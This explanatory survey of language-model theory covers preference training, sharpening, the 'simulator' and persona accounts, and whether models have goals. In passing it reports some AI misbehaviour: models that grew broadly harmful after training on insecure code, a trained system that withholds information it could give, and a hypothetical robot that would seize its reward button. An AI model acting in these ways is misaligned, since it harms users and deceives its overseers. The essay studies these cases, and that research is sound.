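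Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which studies training on human choices between two answers. In a common model of these choices, people prefer answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))})$, where $r$ is the reward assigned to an answer. If the reward for $x$ is 2 higher, people prefer $x$ about 88% of the time. A developer can adjust the language model directly to make the recorded choices likely, or first fit a reward model to the choices and then use RL. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if the optimization is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same set of preferences as the language model.

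The "likelihood" in the paper's title is the likelihood of people's choices, not of text. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't mean that a tuned model returns to the corpus frequencies.

In practice the two routes give different results. When Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize posts, using the same comparisons and optimizer for both routes, the one through a reward model gave better summaries. This is puzzling because a model's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer. After testing several explanations, they favour the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, the reward model learns a simple rule from few examples, and RL then has to search only among models that do well by some simple rule. In support of this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a large one.

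The puzzle is smaller when a program checks the answers. Running a test on a new piece of code produces information that was not in the training data, because nobody knew beforehand whether that code would work.

### Sharpening without training

If RL only concentrates a model on what it already finds likely, a better sampling method should give the same benefit without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete text to the fourth power and rescaling. As with the chess moves, the result differs from that of low-temperature sampling, which works on one token at a time. In the toy corpus the two methods prefer different first words:

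| | Base model | Whole sentences to the fourth power | Each word to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain stops | 35% | 34% | 66% |
| rain continues | 25% | 9% | 17% |
| sun returns | 40% | 58% | 16% |
| First word "rain" | 60% | 42% | 84% |

Working word by word, the program compares 0.60⁴ with 0.40⁴ and strongly favours "rain". Working with whole sentences, it compares 0.35⁴ + 0.25⁴ with 0.40⁴ and favours "sun". *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) relates the two methods by treating the whole-sentence method as word-by-word, low-temperature sampling multiplied by a factor for the quality of what can follow. After "sun" the factor is 1, because only one continuation exists. After "rain" it is 0.583⁴ + 0.417⁴ ≈ 0.15, which penalizes an opening that leads to several middling sentences instead of one good one.

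Computing that factor exactly would mean adding up all possible endings, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on its probability under the base model. It attempts ten rewrites per block, which requires almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

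On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the sampler raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% reached with GRPO. On a programming test, the sampler scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, though the GRPO training used only mathematics. With several attempts per MATH500 problem, the sampler did better than GRPO because its answers stayed varied. But plain low-temperature sampling reached 69.0% on MATH500, so it achieved about two thirds of GRPO's gain without RL or the new method.

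The result has not held on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler on three base models and compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, while using 4% of the RL model's tokens recovered most of the gain. One problem was that long answers more often got stuck in repetition, to which a language model can assign very high probability.

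The formula for the RL optimum suggests a deeper reason. If the reward for a text is the logarithm of its probability under the base model, then $p^*$ is proportional to $p_0^{\,1+1/b}$, and $b = 1/3$ gives the fourth power. Sharpening is therefore equivalent to RL with the base model's log-probability as the only reward. Sharpening never changes which of two texts is more likely, so it helps when the right answer is already the most likely and hurts when it isn't. In the toy corpus, a reward for "rain continues" raises the probability of the least likely sentence from 25% to 71%, while sharpening cuts it to 9%.

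## Is a language model a simulator, and does it remain one after reinforcement learning?

A base model can continue a legal brief, a love letter or a quarrel between strangers, each in a fitting style. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus called such a model a simulator, and called the characters and things that appear in its output simulacra. Janus argued that it is misleading to think of the model as an agent with a purpose or as a machine for answering questions.

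The essay defines a simulator as any model trained with a predictive loss to match existing data, whatever its architecture and whether the data is text, images or game positions. A program simulates something by running the model with autoregressive sampling. The idea of an unfolding scene depends on this sampling, which is not part of the definition.

Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but nobody would treat a failing grade as evidence of a limit in the laws. Similarly, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may answer a question wrongly only because the prompt led it to write as someone who would get it wrong. It therefore makes sense to test a base model with more than one prompt, since no single prompt is sure to bring out the best it can do.

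A model can meet the definition even if nobody would recognize a person in its output. The very simple model behind Shannon's 1948 imitation English qualifies, because counting how often one word follows another is maximum-likelihood training for that model.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a language model a simulator may mean any of three things, and each needs its own support:

| What "simulator" might mean | What would support it | Does a masked diffusion model qualify? |
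|---|---|---|
| The model can continue text as many different sources would | Training to match varied data | Yes |
| The output unfolds step by step, each step building on the last | The sampling procedure | Only loosely, since it fills positions in no fixed order |
| The network internally steps some process forward in time | Evidence from inside the network | Unknown |

iLLaDA, the masked diffusion model, learned from ordinary text with a predictive loss, so it fits janus's definition. But its half-finished outputs are pages with gaps, not earlier moments in a scene. When it writes a dialogue, it can settle on a reply before the question that prompts it. With blocks of 32 tokens the dialogue advances from block to block, though not within one. Janus allowed that the category has fuzzy edges and raised masked models as an uncertain case.

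Ordinary language models generate text in order, but that order can differ from the order of the events described. A detective story may open with the body, and a match report usually gives the final score before describing the goals. A model can also produce output step by step without having a source to imitate, as the controller in early neural architecture search did.

In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) state the claim about the network's internal workings as a "simulator hypothesis". They propose that a model trained to predict text will simulate the causal processes behind the text if the optimization is strong enough. Neither feature of language models implies this. The loss depends only on the network's probabilities, not on how the network arrives at them. Suppose a corpus contains the totals of the numbers from 1 to $n$, worked out by clerks who added them one at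 a time. A network that computes $n(n+1)/2$ predicts 5,050 for $n = 100$ without repeating any of the clerks' additions.

### Predicting without simulating

One critic in the essay's comments called its core thesis wrong, citing Yudkowsky's factoring example, in which re-enacting how the text was written would not help a model predict the prime factors. A defender suggested calling the training target a "prediction objective" instead. The critic replied that most of the essay makes sense only if simulation means stepping a process forward in time.

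Another defender said the claim means that the text is the state of the simulation and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. On this view, it is a mistake to read the claim as saying that the network holds a representation of the world and runs it forward in time to find the next word. This answers the objection but makes the claim much weaker, because any autoregressive sampler has such a rule. As another commenter complained, saying that GPT-4 wrote something because it was simulating a person who would write it does not explain how the network produced the words.

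A related argument shows how predictive training can work against good simulation. A hash is a code that a computer can easily calculate from a phrase but cannot practically turn back into the phrase. Suppose each page in a corpus gives a hash followed by its phrase, and the phrases are too varied to guess. A program could write a convincing new page by choosing a phrase before writing anything, calculating its hash and then writing both.

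Training discourages a model from choosing its own phrase before writing the hash, because the hash on each page comes from somebody else's phrase. If the first character has 16 equally common values, a model that gives each one a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits. A model that chose its own phrase and put 90% on the matching character would have an average loss of about 6.8 bits. The trained model therefore writes a random-looking hash and then a phrase that doesn't fit it. Writing the phrase in hidden notes first would solve the problem, but training on these pages doesn't teach the model to do so.

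### Role play and twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply janus's idea to chatbots. They define the simulator as the base model, autoregressive sampling and a user interface combined, so their definition includes both features. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. They compare this to improvised theatre, because the model doesn't settle on a complete character beforehand. At any point, its probabilities reflect a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

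Their example is the game of twenty questions, with the chatbot "thinking of" an object. Suppose there are eight equally likely objects and each answer rules out half of the remaining ones. After two answers, two objects are left. A person who chose an object at the start will name that one. A perfectly trained model that chose nothing will name each with probability one half. Over many games, the two players produce each transcript equally often, like the hat of sentences and the word-by-word program. But if the user regenerates the model's last reply, the model will name a different object half the time.

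This test works less well after RL, which tends to reduce variety. A chatbot that says "elephant" every time would pass without having chosen an elephant at the start. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a model can also actually commit to an object by writing it in hidden notes, provided the software keeps those notes in the model's input.

Shanahan and colleagues also sort false statements by regenerating answers. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may answer that France are the champions, and will probably do so every time, whereas invented answers vary between attempts. By this test, DeepSeek-V3 invented the three different birthdays it gave for Adam Kalai. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say that the effect of RL on it is unclear.

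### The expert and the two boxes

Janus left open what happens when a text leaves out information that helped determine how it continues. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already worked through a small example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show only the choice and the result:

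| Expert's choice | Result | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Prize | 50% |
| Box 2 | Prize | 50% |

A perfectly trained model gives each box a probability of one half and then, whichever box the expert opens, gives the prize a probability of 1. Both predictions are correct for the expert.

Now the model has to open a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, and that choice becomes part of its input. The model again predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the real chance is one half. Its random choice isn't evidence of where the prize is, but the input looks the same as in the recordings, where opening box 1 was evidence that the prize was there.

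If the model also writes the result, nothing seems wrong, because it produces stories of experts finding prizes in exactly the recorded proportions. The problem appears when the result comes from the world. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation doesn't cover this case, since their learner sees everything the expert's choice depends on.

Ortega and colleagues describe the mistake as conditioning on an action when the model should treat it as an intervention. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the model opens. Conditioning uses Bayes' rule:

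$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were there and if it were not. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a = 1)$, means that somebody set $a$ from outside, without using $\theta$. Those two chances then drop out of the calculation:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = P(\theta = 1) = \tfrac12$$

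The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. What it must not do is learn from having opened it.

The mistake can even raise the probability a model assigns to an option that has just failed. In another example, an expert plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The model should treat its choice as an intervention and lower the probability that machine 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. Conditioning on the choice as if the expert had made it raises the probability to 33%, because an expert's choice would be strong evidence that the machine is best.

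Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds with each method. With conditioning, the imitator settled on the best machine in one game and mostly played a worse one in the other two. With interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of every game. Three games are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the difference.

### A model's own words as evidence

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for chatbots. A user asks who wrote a certain paper. The model doesn't have the answer and guesses "Maxwell", so its input now includes a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such a statement usually know that it's true, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

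This problem arises only when both features are present. The people who wrote the corpus must have known something that they didn't write down, and the sampling procedure must feed the model's output back into its input. Left-to-right order isn't necessary, because a masked diffusion model that uncovered "Maxwell" early would also fill in the surrounding words to fit.

Recent agents still give a lot of weight to statements in their own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that the model had rechecked the grid and found its second choice correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, its preference switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Control sentences showed that the content mattered, not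 just the extra text. Because the researchers wrote the added sentence, this doesn't directly test the effect of the model's own guesses, but the model receives both kinds of text in the same form.

The harm depends on the situation. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, if the user has pasted in the paper's title page, the model doesn't have to guess who wrote it.

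### Training on the model's own actions

A larger model or more recordings of the same kind would not fix the two-box problem, since the model already predicts the recordings perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what the expert would have done. The loss is based on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the history. The model learns to continue from histories in which its own actions give no information about the hidden facts. This requires an expert to be available during training, and Ortega and colleagues considered getting the same result from recordings alone an open problem.

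Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains on its own actions and their real results. When the model opens boxes at random, half of its attempts end with a frog. After training on these attempts, it gives the prize a probability of 50%, which is correct. The training data must leave out the old recordings, or the model needs some way to tell them apart from the new ones. If it trained on an equal mixture without labels, it would learn a probability of 75%. The results must also be real, because a model that trained on its own stories about finding prizes would only confirm its error.

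They also describe a problem with no hidden facts. Players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. All the players in the data choose at random. A model learns from their games, and an operator then asks it to continue a game that ends in a win.

Only a third of the winning games in the data start with a diamond, because most random players who start that way spoil their chances later. The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet it would always win after a diamond, since it continues as a winning player would. It starts with a diamond less often because of later mistakes that random players make but it would not.

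Retraining on its own games corrects this too:

| | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked for a winning game | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

The odds of starting with a diamond double each round, as the odds of a long answer did in Tsilivis and colleagues' model of filtered imitation. In the limit, the model always plays three diamonds. One game in eight in the data was three diamonds, but no player in the data played that way reliably. Training on its own results has given the model a way of playing that it didn't copy from any source.

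### Reward as evidence about the author

RL also trains a model on its own actions, so it can reduce both of these problems. Whether the result is still a simulator depends partly on how far the training goes. Korbak and colleagues showed that, with a KL penalty, the best possible model is the base model updated on the reward as if it were evidence. On that reading, the tuned model still simulates sources from the corpus but gives more weight to those that would earn a high reward.

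*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the strength of the penalty determines how much weight this evidence gets. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while under a weak one the reward counts almost as absolute truth. Suppose experts wrote 1% of the answers to a question and amateurs wrote the rest. Expert answers earn a reward of 1, and amateur answers earn 0. With a penalty strength of $b = 1$, expert answers rise to only 2.7% of the model's answers. With $b = 0.1$ they reach 99.6%, and it seems natural to say that the model now simulates an expert.

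But suppose the scorer also adds 0.01 for opening with a compliment, which one expert in a thousand does. At $b = 0.1$ this hardly matters. At $b = 0.001$ it multiplies the odds of such an opening by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so 96% of the model's answers open with a compliment. The formula is still exact, but "the base model conditioned on an expert author" no longer describes the result well, because the scorer's quirks now affect the answers more than experts' habits do.

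Janus noted in the essay's comments that Anthropic had used a penalty of 0.001 in one paper, and that training stops long before the model reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often add little beyond stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. The model may then stay close to the base model without being the base model conditioned on anything in particular.

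RL doesn't always turn a simulator into something else, because it can also reward good simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that simulates an AI agent's environment, such as a search engine, and reports that RL made its simulations more faithful.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, keep much of the simulator idea in their account of chatbots. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training, including RL, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give its response to its request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

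Their best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

Bayes' rule shows why the request could matter. Suppose there is a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful helper and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur. When the user hasn't asked for insecure code, the helper writes it 0.1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time. One example of unrequested insecure code then raises the probability of a saboteur to about 83%. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. These figures are invented, and training doesn't explicitly do this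 calculation, but the pattern matches the experiments.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an AI assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Learning a fact about a character changed how the model portrayed that character.

Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity. In versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, one feature strongly influenced the harmful behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional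 people.

The internal evidence is more convincing than the behavioural evidence. Marks and colleagues count human-sounding slips in favour of their account, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". They suggest that when a chatbot makes a mistake no person would make, the network is portraying its character badly. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make the account hard to test on behaviour alone. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the internal evidence may also be biased, because features that survive from base training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

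### Behaviour from outside the data

Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning just conditions the base model, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or for a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's.

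The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 variants of the test, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preference between tasks has no effect on how a coin lands, so a pure predictor would not favour heads. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. This explanation would preserve the idea of a character, but the model would no longer be predicting its other sources accurately.

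Outside chat transcripts, tuned models behave much like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a code notebook and continued the file. Some internal features appear only after fine-tuning. In one study they made up less than 1% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how much they affect behaviour.

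Training can change a model's behaviour by changing when it switches between characters it can already write. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. A developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system as a whole withholds information it could give as Alice. The rule for switching would come from the reward, not from anyone in the corpus.

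RL can produce skills without human examples, since programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from scratch. What it adds to a language model is less clear. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which small models seemed to acquire new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles. They cite another in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, which is more in line with Yue and colleagues' results.

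One online critic argues that the persona account fails under strong RL, because such training can make a model's written reasoning less readable, whereas selecting among human characters should leave it sounding human. Marks and colleagues don't think their account clearly predicts readable reasoning. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but if it is only a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's words, it could become strange while the character stays the same.

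They expect larger RL runs to allow more behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Their impression is that the account predicted chatbots' behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though developers greatly increased RL during the year. They think the account might fail for models trained to read industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once, because a character drawn from human writing offers little guidance for either task.

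## Does either feature tell us whether a language model has goals?

Some people cite both features as reasons why a language model can't have goals. Others reply that a model acquires goals once software lets it act through tools, or once developers train it with reinforcement learning. They disagree partly about what "goal" means. In a minimal sense, a program has a goal if it reliably brings about some outcome from many starting points. Some philosophers also require the right history of learning, and many people mean an inner representation of the outcome that guides what the program does.

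### One move at a time

The fact that a program only emits the next token does not show that it has no goals, though this is a common argument. A chess program only emits the next move, so the same reasoning would show that no chess program tries to win. It would also show that a person who speaks one word at a time has nothing to communicate.

Producing one token at a time doesn't show whether a language model has goals, because any strategy can be carried out one step at a time. Any way of playing chess, from planning far ahead to picking legal moves at random, amounts to a rule for choosing the next move in each position. We can't tell whether a program plans ahead or picks at random if we know only that it outputs one move at a time.

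A language model could pursue a lasting goal even though it starts afresh at every token, contrary to a more careful version of the argument. A standard model's internal computations depend only on its parameters and the text so far, but either the parameters or the prompt could supply the same aim at every token. Similarly, a chess program that sees only the current position can play a whole game towards checkmate, because its code supplies the same aim at every move. The model can't keep a private random choice that never reaches the text, such as the object in a game of twenty questions, but this limits the secrets it can hold more than the goals it can pursue.

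Changing the order of output doesn't help us decide whether a model has goals either. In Ma and colleagues' football experiments, the best autoregressive policy and the diffusion policies all won more than 90% of their matches, so a spectator would have the same reason to say that any of them was trying to win.

### An objective that asks only for prediction

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to the training target instead. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that large language models lack one. When Patel suggested that their goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

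He also said that without a goal there is no right thing to say. A corpus records what a person said in some situation but not whether it was a good thing to say, and a model in use gets no feedback on that either. Patel answered that training resembles RL with a very short horizon, since the model guesses a token and then finds out whether it was right. But with a horizon of one token, the model isn't rewarded for how its guess affects later events.

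The best case for Sutton's view comes from teacher forcing. The training text is fixed before the model sees it, so the model's output can't change what comes next, and training can't give it credit for doing so. Suppose half the interviewers in a corpus ask a yes-or-no question, after which the reply costs 1 bit to predict. The other half ask an open question, after which the reply costs 9 bits. A model could make its work easier by favouring yes-or-no questions, but only if its own questions were the ones that people answered:

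| Who asks the questions | Probability the model gives to a yes-or-no question | Loss on the question | Average loss on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the corpus | 50% | 1.00 bits | 5.0 bits |
| People in the corpus | 90% | 1.74 bits | 5.0 bits |
| The model | 50% | Not scored | 5.0 bits |
| The model | 90% | Not scored | 1.8 bits |

With corpus text, leaning towards the easy question raises the model's loss by 0.74 bits and has no benefit. If a developer let the model interview real people and scored only its predictions of their replies, the same habit would reduce its loss.

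The pre-caching experiments by Wu and colleagues don't contradict this. Training does reward a network for computing something early that will help it predict a later token. But the later token comes from the corpus whatever the network does, so training rewards the network for preparing for that token, never for causing it to appear. The same is true of masked diffusion, because the lack of incentive is due to the source of the training text, not the order of the tokens.

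### Predictions that change what they predict

Once a model is in use, its predictions can influence events even though training never rewarded it for influencing them. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20% plus half the probability that a widely read forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 40%, the chance becomes 20% + 20% = 40%, so the forecast is exactly right.

Write $f$ for the announced probability and $g(f)$ for the real one after the announcement. The forecaster's average loss is

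$$L(f) = -g(f)\ln f - \big(1-g(f)\big)\ln(1-f)$$

and its slope has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{df} = \left[\frac{1-g(f)}{1-f} - \frac{g(f)}{f}\right] + g'(f)\,\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The bracket measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it is zero when $f = g(f)$. The last term is the credit for changing the truth. At 40% this term is positive, so a forecaster that received the credit would announce a lower chance of a run. Its loss is lowest when it announces about 18%. The real chance is then 29%, so the forecast is wrong, but the average loss is about 5% lower because a less likely run makes the outcome easier to predict.

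Likelihood training leaves the last term out because it treats the records as fixed. If developers keep retraining the forecaster on records made after its earlier announcements, a forecast of 20% becomes 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, and approaches 40%. The forecaster affects the bank at every stage, but nothing in its training pushes it towards outcomes that would improve its score. So Sutton is right that training a model to predict a fixed record gives it no incentive to steer outcomes.

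### What the missing incentive leaves open

A model trained to match the data may still have goals, because the training objective doesn't determine what the network learns. Two networks with the same loss on the corpus can behave quite differently when a user connects them to a command line, which may rarely happen in the corpus.

There is also reason to expect something goal-like in a language model. Much of the corpus was written by people trying to get things. A tenant who wants her deposit back will probably threaten to sue after the landlord refuses, while one who wants to stay on good terms will probably apologize. A model that represents what the tenant wants will predict her next letter better, so likelihood training favors representing her aim. When an operator then samples from the model, it writes letters aimed at getting the deposit back. This doesn't settle whether the aim belongs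 to the model or only to a simulacrum, though the effect on the landlord may be the same either way.

Sutton resists this kind of inference. When Patel argued that emulating the internet requires a model of the world, Sutton replied that the network only mimics people who have one. But to mimic a person who adapts her letters to the landlord's replies, the network must adapt its letters too. Sutton's objection is stronger when applied to learning during use, since the model's parameters don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed out that models do revise their approach within a single piece of reasoning, but Sutton didn't count this as learning.

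Sutton also does not apply his argument to every language model. When asked about systems that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he agreed that they can have the goal of finding a proof and that their developers in some way gave it to them. His claim therefore concerns models trained only to predict, and goals that involve acting in the physical world, where he thinks a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

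Richard Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. One participant in the discussion at *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objected that the goals might belong to somebody else, as they do with an intelligent servant. Another argued that a system that only minimizes its prediction error would still learn powerful abstractions, because it has to compress its data. On either view, a model could be highly intelligent without goals of its own.

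### A predictor in a loop with tools

Developers often place a language model inside a program that runs its commands and adds the results to its input. The claim that this turns a predictor into an agent is partly right, because an output such as a search query or a line of code then affects the world, and the results affect the model's next output. In ordinary sampling, the model's output affects only its own later input.

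The loop makes it possible to correct mistakes. Suppose a command fails half the time for unpredictable reasons. A script that runs it once has a 50% chance of success, while a model that reads each result and retries after a failure, making up to five attempts in total, has about a 97% chance. The model reaches the same outcome by different routes depending on what happens, which is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

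But the loop doesn't supply an outcome to pursue. If Shannon's word-frequency program were in the same loop, it would emit gibberish, receive error messages and emit more gibberish. A thermostat is also in a loop, since the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next, but few people would call it an agent in any interesting sense. The loop also doesn't change the model's parameters. It may even cause new mistakes, such as the one in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, where an imitator treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is.

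The goal often comes from the prompt. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, language models controlled the inhabitants of a simulated town, and software stored each character's observations and fed them back to the model. The researchers specified that one character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. She spent the day inviting people, and the party took place. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that little besides this goal unifies her many conversations, and notes that these agents consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new.

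In such a system the goal belongs to the combination of model, prompt and memory. If the researchers delete the line about the party, the same network will run a character with other plans. It can also play both sides of a negotiation, prompted to get a high price on one side and a low price on the other. Dung and Thormann (2026), who study explanations of models' deception as role play, leave open whether mental states would belong to a model instance, a conversation thread or something else, and cite Goldstein and Lederman on the question.

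What matters here is that a model's output affects its later input, which doesn't require writing left to right. It can happen command by command as well as token by token. For example, a masked diffusion model could fill in a whole command over several passes, send it and read the result.

### Learning from the consequences of one's outputs

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) defends the idea that RL produces agents and imitation doesn't. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning has to establish the connection between the two. If a bird finds red pellets tasty and learns to peck when its visual system registers red, Dretske counts its pecking as an action.

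Butlin thinks this condition is too weak. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, also learned to give certain outputs when its internal states registered certain things, such as pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

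Q-learning, a standard RL method, shows what he means. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the new state, $a'$ the best action there, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Suppose one move earns 1 point at once and ends the episode, while another earns nothing but leads to a position where a further move earns 10. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program makes each correction in full. After it has once earned the 10 points, it values the further move at 10. The next time it reaches that position, the move that led there gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from then on the program prefers it to the immediate point. It makes the move because of where the move leads.

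Base models fail Butlin's test because their outputs don't affect their inputs during training. He adds that the way people use these models obscures this. Someone who samples an essay from a model feeds each output back in, so it would be useful for the model to be able to choose one word for the sake of a later one, but it hasn't been trained to choose words for their consequences. The model would still fail the test if it looked ahead at possible continuations, as beam search does, only to predict the next word more accurately.

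He does describe how prediction could lead to agency. A model trained on dialogue might predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If the system could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply accordingly, it would be acting instrumentally.

Butlin says that a network trained to copy an RL agent's recorded behaviour is not itself an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its own training was insensitive to the value of its outputs. Many readers will find this hard to accept. An RL system whose parameters no longer change remains an agent, because past consequences still explain its behaviour. The distinction matters for language models because developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one that has been through RL. By Butlin's test, the larger model could have goals, but the small one would have none even if it copied the larger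 one perfectly.

Much RL fine-tuning is a borderline case because it scores a single answer to a single question. Butlin excludes programs that choose among slot machines with unknown payouts, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. If the whole answer counts as one choice, the model is like these programs. If each token counts as a choice, every choice changes the next input, and training uses the final score to credit all of them, which is enough for Butlin in other cases. A simple policy-gradient method makes the same updates under both descriptions. The difficulty goes away when training includes tools or many turns of conversation, since the model then learns from how the world or the user responds.

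The order in which a system generates tokens doesn't matter for Butlin's test when the world responds to the system's actions. RL-D², the diffusion policy for football, meets both of his conditions because each set of actions changes the match, and training credits those actions with the reward that follows.

Butlin says that having a "goal" here means that a standard of success applies to the whole system because of how it learned. The system need not have an aim in mind. His standard is greater reward over an episode, which raises the question of whether the trained system pursues reward.

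### Does the reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning (RL) usually doesn't produce reward optimizers, by which he means systems that would reliably take the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the reward. He says the definition of RL doesn't guarantee such systems, because reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it.

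The toy language model rewarded for "rain continues" is the simplest example of this. Its input never included the reward, and the finished model is a short table of word probabilities with no entry for reward.

Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, with a person pressing a button to reward it. During training, the robot's computations concern rubbish, bins and how to move, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later understands what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and the robot would leave the rubbish uncollected.

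Turner argues that training a system by selecting for high reward need not make it want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

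Turner limits his argument to methods that use reward to adjust a policy directly, like those developers use on language models, and excludes programs that explicitly plan for reward. Critics respond that even the methods he covers can produce a network that does such planning internally. If so, his claim that reward is not by definition the policy's goal still holds, but his forecast about what training will produce is less certain.

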